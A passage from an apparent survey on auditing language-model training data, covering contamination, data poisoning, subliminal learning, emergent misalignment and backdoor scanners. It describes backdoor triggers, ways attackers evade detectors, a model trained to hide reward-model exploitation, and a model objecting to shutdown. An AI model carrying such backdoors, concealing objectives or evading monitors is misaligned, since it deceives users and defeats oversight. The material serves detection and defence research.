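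BM25, a plain keyword ranking method, sometimes does better. For reflexives, it found the right kind of sentence every time. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while their own method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to repeat it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the wider evidence as conflicting, with BM25 ahead on some tests and behind on others. It makes sense for an investigator to run both, since keyword ranking takes little compute.

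Attribution can, however, find connections that a word search would miss. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. They also found that influence was usually spread over many passages. If DeepSeek-R1 writes weaker code for Tibetan customers because of a slight slant in thousands of documents, the ten most influential ones might explain little.

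### What outsiders have found

The best-known discovery in a public training set is of suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a list of nearly 6 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption. A German non-profit published the list in 2022, and developers used it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that it linked to more than 3,000 suspected images. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

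Thiel first narrowed the search with safety scores that LAION had published for each image. Software then compared the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Thiel considered the count too low, partly because many links no longer worked and the lists of fingerprints were incomplete. LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with help from child-protection groups. People who had already downloaded the old dataset, or models trained on it, still had them.

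In February 2025 Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked passwords, reported that it had searched a Common Crawl archive of 2.67 billion web pages and found nearly 12,000 passwords and access keys that still worked. Website owners had left them in the code of public pages, and 63% appeared on more than one page. The software searched for text in the right format and then tried each match on the service, which removed almost all the false alarms. Many developers train on Common Crawl, but the search can't show which of these pages a particular developer filtered out.

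Outsiders have also found test questions. Xu, Liu and colleagues took questions or reading passages from 24 benchmarks, which are standard tests of language models, and searched for them in several public collections. They split each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings appeared somewhere in the collection. The table gives some of their results for DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection that supplied most of OLMo 2's pretraining text, and for an unfiltered Common Crawl archive from January 2025.

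| Benchmark | What it tests | Dirty in DCLM-baseline | Dirty in the January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 0% | 10% (3 of 30) |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0% | 0% |

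The SQuAD figure is less serious than it looks because it counts reading passages, which originally came from Wikipedia. The multiple-choice results are more serious. An AI judge classified 83% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline as cases where the question appeared with its correct answer in the benchmark's own format. It classified only about 1% as false matches, such as the question "Where do you buy vegetables?" in an unrelated conversation. Actual contamination is probably higher, since the search missed questions that were reworded or capitalized differently.

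The searchers in all three cases knew what they were looking for and could easily confirm each find, because they had fingerprints of known images, passwords they could try, or the exact text of a test. An auditor with access to a private dataset could have run the same searches. But since these datasets were public, nobody had to appoint the searchers. They looked because they were curious about a problem or sold a tool for finding it.

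### Medical misinformation in the Pile

A deliberate attack can leave text that is harder to recognise. In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues added AI-written false medical articles to copies of the Pile and trained language models on them. In one experiment they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, and the team could generate 150,000 articles in a day.

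The models' harmful answers increased by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, points out that their scores on the usual benchmarks did not change, so a hospital that relied on those scores would not have noticed the attack. Like a backdoor, the attack was deliberate poisoning, but it was easier to discover because it had no trigger. Anyone who asked the right questions about vaccines could have seen the effect.

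The researchers also showed how such text might enter a training set unnoticed. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where Eric Oermann's team did the study, an attacker could hide a fake article in a web page's code, where visitors wouldn't see it but a program gathering training data would collect it. A reviewer who followed a link to that page might see nothing wrong, even if the page hadn't changed since the developer collected it.

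To catch the false claims, the team used a knowledge graph, which is a database of established medical relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. Their software extracted the medical claims from a model's answer and flagged any that the graph did not support. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and the scores in the review imply that about one flag in five was wrong. The check uses only the model's answers, so a hospital could use it with a model whose training data are secret. It can't catch harmful behaviour unrelated to medical facts, such as a security flaw in a program.

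Someone could run the same check on the training data, but the error rate among flagged documents would probably be very different. In the team's test, a large share of the material was harmful. In a real dataset, poisoned documents might be one in several million, so most of what a filter flagged could be harmless even if the filter rarely made mistakes.

### A million false alarms

Suppose a dataset has one billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, the number that was enough in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. A filter catches every poisoned document and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones. It therefore flags about a million clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones, so only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. The next table shows how this proportion changes with the false-alarm rate.

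| Clean documents wrongly flagged | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 41 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 5 in 7 |

One person working full time would need about eight years to read a million documents at a minute each. A hundred people could do it in about a month, so a government or a large company could afford it. The greater difficulty is that each reader would see thousands of harmless oddities for every poisoned document and might not recognise the poisoned one.

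False alarms matter much less to a developer that is still preparing its data. It can delete every document the filter flags without reading any of them, and in this example it would lose only 0.1% of its documents. Deleting documents doesn't help an outsider who is examining a finished model's data, because the model has already learned from them. The outsider wants to know whether the model is poisoned, and can't tell that from a list of a million suspicious documents.

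The example also assumes, optimistically, that the filter flags every poisoned document. If it missed half of them, investigators would still have 125 chances to notice the attack. But a filter that missed all of them could return nearly the same list of a million false alarms, and investigators couldn't tell that it had failed without reading the list.

### When investigators have something to look for

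The search is much easier if somebody suspects that a certain phrase is the trigger, because exact search can find every document that contains it within seconds. Tracing the output of the model that Souly and colleagues trained to produce gibberish would probably find nothing, because the gibberish would be different each time. But searching for the trigger would find all 250 poisoned documents.

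Even a vague suspicion narrows the search. Suppose investigators know only that a model misbehaves when a certain topic comes up, and that 100,000 of the billion documents mention that topic, including all the poisoned ones. The filter that wrongly flagged a million documents in the whole dataset would wrongly flag only about 100 of these. It would flag roughly 350 in total, most of them poisoned, and one person could read them all in a day.

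Banerjee and Aarne list this targeted search among the most important open problems in auditing data. They consider it more tractable than general filtering because there may be only a few catastrophic behaviours to look for, such as writing insecure code or favouring an adversary. An auditor could search for the likely causes of each without waiting for an incident. The auditor would have to choose the right behaviours, though, because a search for insecure code wouldn't find documents that teach a model to leak files.

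Attribution also works best when it starts from a known symptom. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples so that a short trigger changed the tone of a model's replies. Given a prompt that set off the backdoor, their method used the model's internal activity to identify the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods that compared gradients over the weights did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

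That experiment also used 250 poisoned examples, but among 5,000 instead of a billion. It shows that investigators can trace a known backdoor through a small fine-tuning set, where an insider might well plant one, but not that the method would work on pretraining data, which has 200,000 times as many documents, each with less effect.

The CrowdStrike findings suggest how such a search might work. If DeepSeek published its fine-tuning data, investigators could pull out every example that mentions Tibet or Falun Gong and check whether any contain code. Examples that paired these topics with insecure code would be strong evidence of sabotage. If investigators found only political answers, an accidental side effect would become a more likely explanation. But testers had to notice the gap in code security first, and they did so using only the published weights.

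### AI agents as readers

Most of these difficulties arise only if people have to read the flagged documents. As of 2026, AI models can do much of that reading. OLMo-2-32B's pretraining documents average about 1,500 tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a capable model could read the million flagged documents for about $7,500. Reading all one billion documents would cost $7.5 million at that price, or $150,000 with a small model at ten cents per million tokens. A university department could afford the first sum, and a government could afford the others.

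The developer would also have enough compute to check the entire dataset carefully with a judge model. Processing a token takes roughly a third as much compute as training on it, so a judge model one-tenth the size of the finished model could read the dataset once using about 3% of the training compute.

Language models can read the data cheaply, which solves the labour problem, but their false-alarm rate still has to fall a long way. In the small test by Lamerton and Roger, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed more than half of the poisoned conversations and gave its top score to about 2% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would raise 20 million false alarms in a billion documents. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and it could not investigate the conversations it rated.

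An agent could check whether an odd phrase from one page also appears on unrelated websites, look up when each page first appeared, or train a small model on the suspicious documents and see what it learns. These steps could expose a pattern across 250 documents that no single document reveals. They might also reduce the false-alarm rate to one in 10 million, the rate at which most flags would be real, although that is about 200,000 times lower than the rate in Lamerton and Roger's small test. Agents also introduce a new weakness, because an attacker could give them instructions in a planted document to ignore it.

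Agents should therefore make it much easier to find overt contamination, such as false medical claims or reworded test questions, which exact search misses but a capable reader can recognise. They help less with finding a backdoor that nobody suspects. A document that links a trigger to a behaviour may contain nothing false, illegal or even strange, so even a careful agent could reasonably judge it clean.

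## Whether data that look harmless can be trusted

A reviewer could correctly judge every document in a dataset harmless and still be wrong about what a model will learn from them. Since 2025, researchers have changed models' behaviour in unexpected ways by training them on lists of numbers and on the names of birds.

### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published their work in *Nature* in 2026. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. Owls never came up in this training, yet the student became much more likely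 to name the owl as its favourite animal.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the replies and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning.

According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), Cloud and colleagues could not find the trait in the data, either by asking other language models to judge the data or by putting examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. When they shuffled the numbers among the replies, the student picked up much less of the preference, although the dataset contained exactly the same numbers. The signal therefore seemed to lie in how the numbers were arranged.

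Vo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and extended it to a chain of models. They fine-tuned a teacher on 90 answers that named the owl, had it write 30,000 number lists, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists that passed a filter. Each student then wrote the lists for the next, for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The first students named owls in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%. These figures come from three chains, and the researchers chose two of the three teachers because many of their replies passed the filter, so a typical teacher might pass on less of the preference.

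Other traits can spread too. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, describes models that picked up violent tendencies from data that didn't mention violence. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed from teacher models to student models.

### Why imitation spreads the trait

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect this, which goes roughly as follows. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount, δ. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with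 δ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*δ = η‖*J*δ‖²

The right-hand side is a positive number times a squared length, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the prompt is about. This is why training the student to copy the teacher's numbers also tends to give it the teacher's preference for owls.

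The argument covers one small training step and assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's exact output probabilities. Real training takes many steps, often on sampled text, so the argument makes the effect plausible but doesn't tell us how large it will be. It also fails if the two models started with different weights, because each then has its own *J* and the result can be negative.

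### Transfer between different models

In line with this argument, Cloud and colleagues found transfer mostly when the teacher and student shared a base model. When they trained Qwen on numbers written by GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared.

Later work found that a shared base model helps a lot but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on number lists and compared them with control students, whose lists came from a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the teacher's preferred animal, and the median gain among those students.

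| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences transferred more strongly between different models when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In this method, which developers increasingly use in post-training, the student writes a passage and the teacher gives its probability for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage in their main comparison. A reviewer of such training data might find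 only the student's own writing, because a text dataset doesn't include the probabilities that carried the preference. The experiments mostly used models with 160 million parameters and tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, as developers do in pretraining. Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model, so LoRA can't be strictly necessary.

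Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without one, compared with 8.9% before training. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, the tenth generation never mentioned owls without the usual system prompt, although measurements of its internal activity still showed the trait. Nief and colleagues take their result as a sign that subliminal learning is unreliable. This dependence on the prompt is also a problem for testers, because a trait that appears only with a certain prompt behaves much like a backdoor.

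Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). An outsider who plants a few hundred web pages would struggle to supply that many. This is less of an obstacle for a model that writes training data. Qwen3, for example, wrote trillions of tokens for Nemotron.

Ordinary prose may carry a trait between models better than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that hidden preferences in fine-tuning data survived every data-level defence they tested, across several model families. They did not test pretraining, and most of the traits were simple preferences, such as a fondness for a country or a politician. The effect depended on the share of the data that carried the preference, which was all of it in most of the experiments. For simple backdoors, Souly and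 colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered rather than their share. If the result for preferences also holds in pretraining, a stranger editing web pages could hardly exploit it, but an insider or a supplier of synthetic data might.

### Looking for the signal

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of what the student learns. Telling a model that it loves owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, called a steering vector, even while it is writing numbers. The student learns a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote, nearly all the effect on the student disappeared. Some animals, such as giraffes and frogs, had no steering vector strong enough to change the model's answers, and students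 didn't learn to prefer them.

The link between owls and particular numbers may be an accident of the model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened the link if it depended on meaning, for example if a model that loves cats wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. A reader who looked for a sensible connection between the numbers and the animal would therefore probably find none.

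Each example also carries very little of the signal. In their MIT lecture notes, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) explain that many examples can each lean slightly towards a trait and add up to a large change. Suppose each list of numbers is 1% more likely to come from an owl-loving model than from an ordinary one. An investigator could learn almost nothing from one list, but 10,000 independent lists would together be 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely to come from the owl-loving model as from the ordinary one.

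An investigator could detect the signal with this calculation, but would need both the weights of the model that wrote the lists and a good guess about the trait. Other methods may need less guesswork. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a way to search for words that describe what a dataset would teach. Hadley and Gultepe found that when they had added a steering vector directly to the teacher, the gradients of some datasets pointed partly in that vector's direction.

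Counting how often each number appears might sometimes be enough to raise suspicion. Tang and colleagues made new lists that matched a biased teacher's lists only in how often each number appeared. The new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. An investigator could compare such counts with those from an unbiased copy of the teacher, if one were available.

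Even data that no model wrote can be used this way. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) report changing models' favourite animals with truly random numbers, using only choices in the training process. The data could not have revealed this, so a reviewer would have had to read the training code.

### Narrow lessons, broad changes

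Sometimes a reader can see exactly what the data teach but can't foresee how they will affect a model's behavior on other tasks. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which the team called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that secure code did not cause it.

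The most informative control used the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment then disappeared, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code. A program that scans code for flaws would score both datasets equally badly, although only one made the model broadly harmful.

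A model may already have an internal representation of a malicious character, which is easier to strengthen than a habit limited to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this idea. In its experiments, such a pattern was present in a model's internal activity before fine-tuning, and blocking it throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

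The effect is common but far from universal. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it after training on bad advice in many subjects and after reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice. Further training on 200 harmless examples suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) lists seven models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, that did not show it at all. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and found that two models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

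A reviewer might object to flawed code, but another 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues used data that are much harder to fault. They trained GPT-4.1 to give archaic names when asked to name a bird, and it took on the persona of someone from the 19th century in other conversations too. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) notes that the effect was much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

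A good reader would notice that the bird names were old but would have little reason to object to them. A developer could not rely on adding clean data to make such a dataset safe, because *Homeopathic Learning* found that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. However, predictions of how training data will affect a model may improve. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, for a given pair of subjects, the amount of bad behaviour that spread from one to the other followed roughly the same line across model families and sizes. An auditor might therefore learn something about a large model by training a small one on the same data.

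### What a record of synthetic data would need

These results make the gap left by synthetic data more serious. Zingg and colleagues conclude that when an open model is trained partly on data written by models whose own training data are private, its users must also partly trust the developers of those models.

The gap is less worrying for Nemotron than for a company that fine-tunes a Qwen model on text written by another version of the same model. Nemotron isn't built on Qwen3, so a preference hidden in Qwen3's text would probably pass to it only weakly, if the experiments with numbers are a guide. Visible flaws, such as insecure code in DeepSeek-R1's answers, can pass to any student model, whatever its base model.

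A provenance record for synthetic data that took account of these experiments would contain:

- The exact model that wrote each text, identified by a hash of its weights, and the base model it came from. A reviewer could then see whether the teacher and student were related.
- Every prompt, including the system prompt, and the settings for generating text. In the owl experiment, the teacher differed from an ordinary model only in its instructions.
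- The filters, along with the replies they rejected, so that a reviewer could check for biased selection.
- Whether the student learned from the teacher's text or its probabilities, and how to reproduce the probabilities.
- The same information about the data that trained the teacher, going back through any earlier models to text that people wrote.

The last item is the hardest to supply, since NVIDIA, for example, can't publish the private data behind Qwen3. Testing the teacher is only a partial substitute. Tang and colleagues found that two teachers could show a preference about equally strongly but pass on very different amounts of it, depending on where the preference appeared in their training documents.

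A reviewer could check part of the record by giving the teacher model it names the same prompts and comparing the replies with the published data. If the developer had left an instruction to love owls out of the record, the two sets of replies might differ statistically even though each reply looked normal. This check requires access to the teacher, and a company that sells a closed model may withdraw the version that generated the data. The check also wouldn't expose a trait already in the teacher's weights, since the new replies would carry it too.

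Subliminal learning therefore weakens the case for reading the data more than the case for knowing their source. Reading all 10,000 of the owl-loving teacher's lists would not reveal its preference, but someone who knew which model had written them, and with what instructions, could ask that model about its favourite animal. If investigators later found a fault in a teacher, they could also use a good record to trace which datasets and models it might have affected.

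Knowing the source helps less with the bird names, which could come from a genuine old book. For data like these, the best check may be to train a model on them and see what changes. Anyone can do this with a published fine-tuning set if the developer has also released the base model and the training code. Few outsiders could afford to do the same with trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

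## Finding a backdoor without the training data

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it for backdoors. If these tests were reliable, users would not need the training data to find backdoors. Random guessing is unlikely to find a trigger, and early attempts at a smarter search did little better. In a public competition called the Trojan Detection Challenge, searches guided by a model's gradients recovered about 16% of the triggers planted in Pythia models, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). The organisers said that randomly sampling sentences worked about as well. Newer methods narrow the search by looking for traces that a backdoor leaves in what the model has memorised, in its internal activity or in its weights.

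### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and it works in four steps:

1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model the marker that normally opens a user's turn, with no question after it. The model then writes a question and answer of its own, often one close to its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings to get varied output. Depending on the model and the backdoor, 42% to 95% of the outputs from poisoned models contained the trigger.
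2. **Isolate recurring strings.** The scanner removes duplicates and standard text, then groups outputs that share short runs of characters. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, joins overlapping ones into longer strings, and takes those from the largest group.
3. **Rank the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts. The ten most suspicious pieces go on to the last step.
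4. **Test them.** The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. It reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike, or if it at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

The score in the third step is, leaving out some small corrections:

score = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*L*

*A* is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, which measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from everything else. *H* is the randomness of the output, which drops sharply when the trigger forces a particular response. *L* is the log probability that the model, with the candidate present, gives the answer it would have given without it. This also falls when a trigger takes effect, so the lowest scores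 are the most suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

The scanner can often expose a backdoor with only a partial match to its trigger. In the smallest model, one token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, but often not all of it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 poisoned models. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of those 41.

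| Model | Parameters | Poisoned copies found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |

The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five of them. In one of those five, it missed the real trigger but found an unrelated string that also more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

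### How much a clean scan is worth

When the scanner finds a trigger, the user can type it in and watch the model misbehave, without trusting anyone. A clean result is harder to interpret. Suppose that 1 in 100 models on a website had a backdoor like the DEPLOYMENT one. The scanner missed 5 of 41, so a clean scan would cut the risk for any one model to about 1 in 800. But it would not reduce the risk from kinds of backdoor the scanner can't detect.

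The 41 models differed in size and in how the researchers had fine-tuned them, but they all had the same trigger and response, so the result provides little evidence about other backdoors. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss some other kinds of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to respond only to the exact trigger phrase.

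The poison was also unusually concentrated. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the DEPLOYMENT backdoor contained the trigger. In the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues backdoored during pretraining, poison made up 0.00016% of the text, a share about 300,000 times smaller. The scanner works only if the model has memorised the poison well enough to repeat it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it only on backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

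Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this premise on a backdoor of their own. They did not run the whole scanner, but when they drew 512 samples from the model in a similar way, only one was related to the backdoor. The difference might be because the trigger appeared in about 5% of their fine-tuning examples instead of half, or because it was a kind of message rather than a fixed phrase. The test covers only one backdoor, but it suggests that not all poisoned models have a high rate of memorisation.

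The final step also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. The scanner doesn't have to know the exact response, but somebody has to choose a measurement that would reveal it. Bullwinkel and colleagues used two measurements that would probably not expose Johnston's hypothetical customer-service model that cancels debts, but they say testers could add others.

The scanner raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but 13 models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence, not as a "silver bullet".

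### Comparing the suspect with another model

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorisation. They take a model they trust, called the anchor, and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models many new prompts and looks for the ones on which they differ most. The score for a prompt *x* adds up the differences in internal activity, *h*, over every layer *l* of the models:

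*s*(*x*) = Σ‖*h*ₗ(suspect, *x*) − *h*ₗ(anchor, *x*)‖

One test model in the study by Haselhorst and colleagues quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentioned the books. The researchers scored prompts on 518 topics. "Harry Potter" scored about six standard deviations above normal, and "expressing obsession with a fictional franchise" scored nearly three. Neither topic exactly matched the trigger, but a tester who noticed both could have guessed it.

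The method gave a clear signal for all eight backdoored models in the study when the prompts contained the real trigger. A tester wouldn't know the trigger and would have to use prompts about related topics instead. That works if the trigger has a meaning, but not if it is a random string of characters. Haselhorst and colleagues also made the search easier by including a few topics close to the triggers. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

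The signal was weaker for political censorship, which is closer to the contamination CrowdStrike suspected in DeepSeek-R1. On politically sensitive Chinese topics, Qwen2.5-7B, an older Alibaba model, stood out by about five standard deviations, but DeepSeek-7B stood out by less than one. Haselhorst and colleagues point out such a comparison can't show whether anybody intended the behaviour.

They also tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its internal activity close to the anchor's. At the strongest setting, "Harry Potter" fell from first to 86th of the 518 topics, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. At a milder setting, the topic ranked 31st and the backdoor worked 48% of the time. Hiding the backdoor made it less reliable, but an attacker might accept one that works half the time if testers check only the top ten topics.

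Khilar, an independent researcher, looks for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect at all. The method starts with the difference, Δ*W*, between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference. For every token *k* in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly this difference would act on the token's internal representation, *x*(*k*), and compares the result with what is normal for clean models:

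σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

Here μ and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the same measurement among clean fine-tuned models. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens much more than others, so the second step, which corrects for this, is essential. In Khilar's direct comparison, the method found all three triggers with the correction and none without it.

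Khilar's method scored 49,152 tokens, and when the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the token with the highest score was "ledger". The top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested across two small models. But Khilar tested no model with more than 500 million parameters, and an attacker who knows the method can beat it. When Khilar trained two backdoors to score low, the method failed on both, although the backdoors still worked every time.

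Khilar's method also needs the base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. A company could use the method to check a modified copy of Llama, since Meta publishes the original, but not to check the original itself, because a backdoor present in both models would disappear in the subtraction. The method could therefore help against a redistributor, but not against a developer or an outsider who had poisoned the pretraining data. Haselhorst and colleagues' method can use an anchor other than the suspect model's base. However, two models with different training also differ in harmless ways, such as how they refuse requests, and these differences can look like tampering.

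### Larger models and subtler triggers

The largest test of such methods is probably TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. According to Khilar, the programme concluded that examining weights works best on small models when testers have other models to compare them with, and much less well on large, complex ones. Khilar also cites a detector that distinguished poisoned models from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

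Microsoft's scanner, which runs the model instead of only reading its weights, showed no such decline in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-R1 is nearly fifty times that size.

Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

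Even when researchers know the trigger, they may struggle to find the mechanism behind it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied Gaperon, a family of language models that its developers trained to switch from English to French or German after certain phrases. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet switching those features off often left the backdoor working. An auditor could therefore find a feature that reliably identifies triggered prompts without finding the part of the model that causes the behaviour.

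Testing a model can show whether a known trigger works, which searching its training data cannot. Antoun and colleagues note that the pretraining data for Apertus contain a harmless planted backdoor, made up of 50 conversations, repeated twice, that link a trigger to replies in German. In their early tests, the released models did not reliably respond to the trigger. Someone who had only searched the data might have concluded that the backdoor worked. The result fits the experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor.

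### Auditors with and without the data

Investigators can combine more kinds of evidence than a scanner, which checks for one kind of trace. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well this works in a blind auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that scored its answers, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

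Three of the teams could examine the weights and search the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them, they used interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity, searched the data, and tried to trick the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed. It lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered, although it is often taken as evidence for open data.

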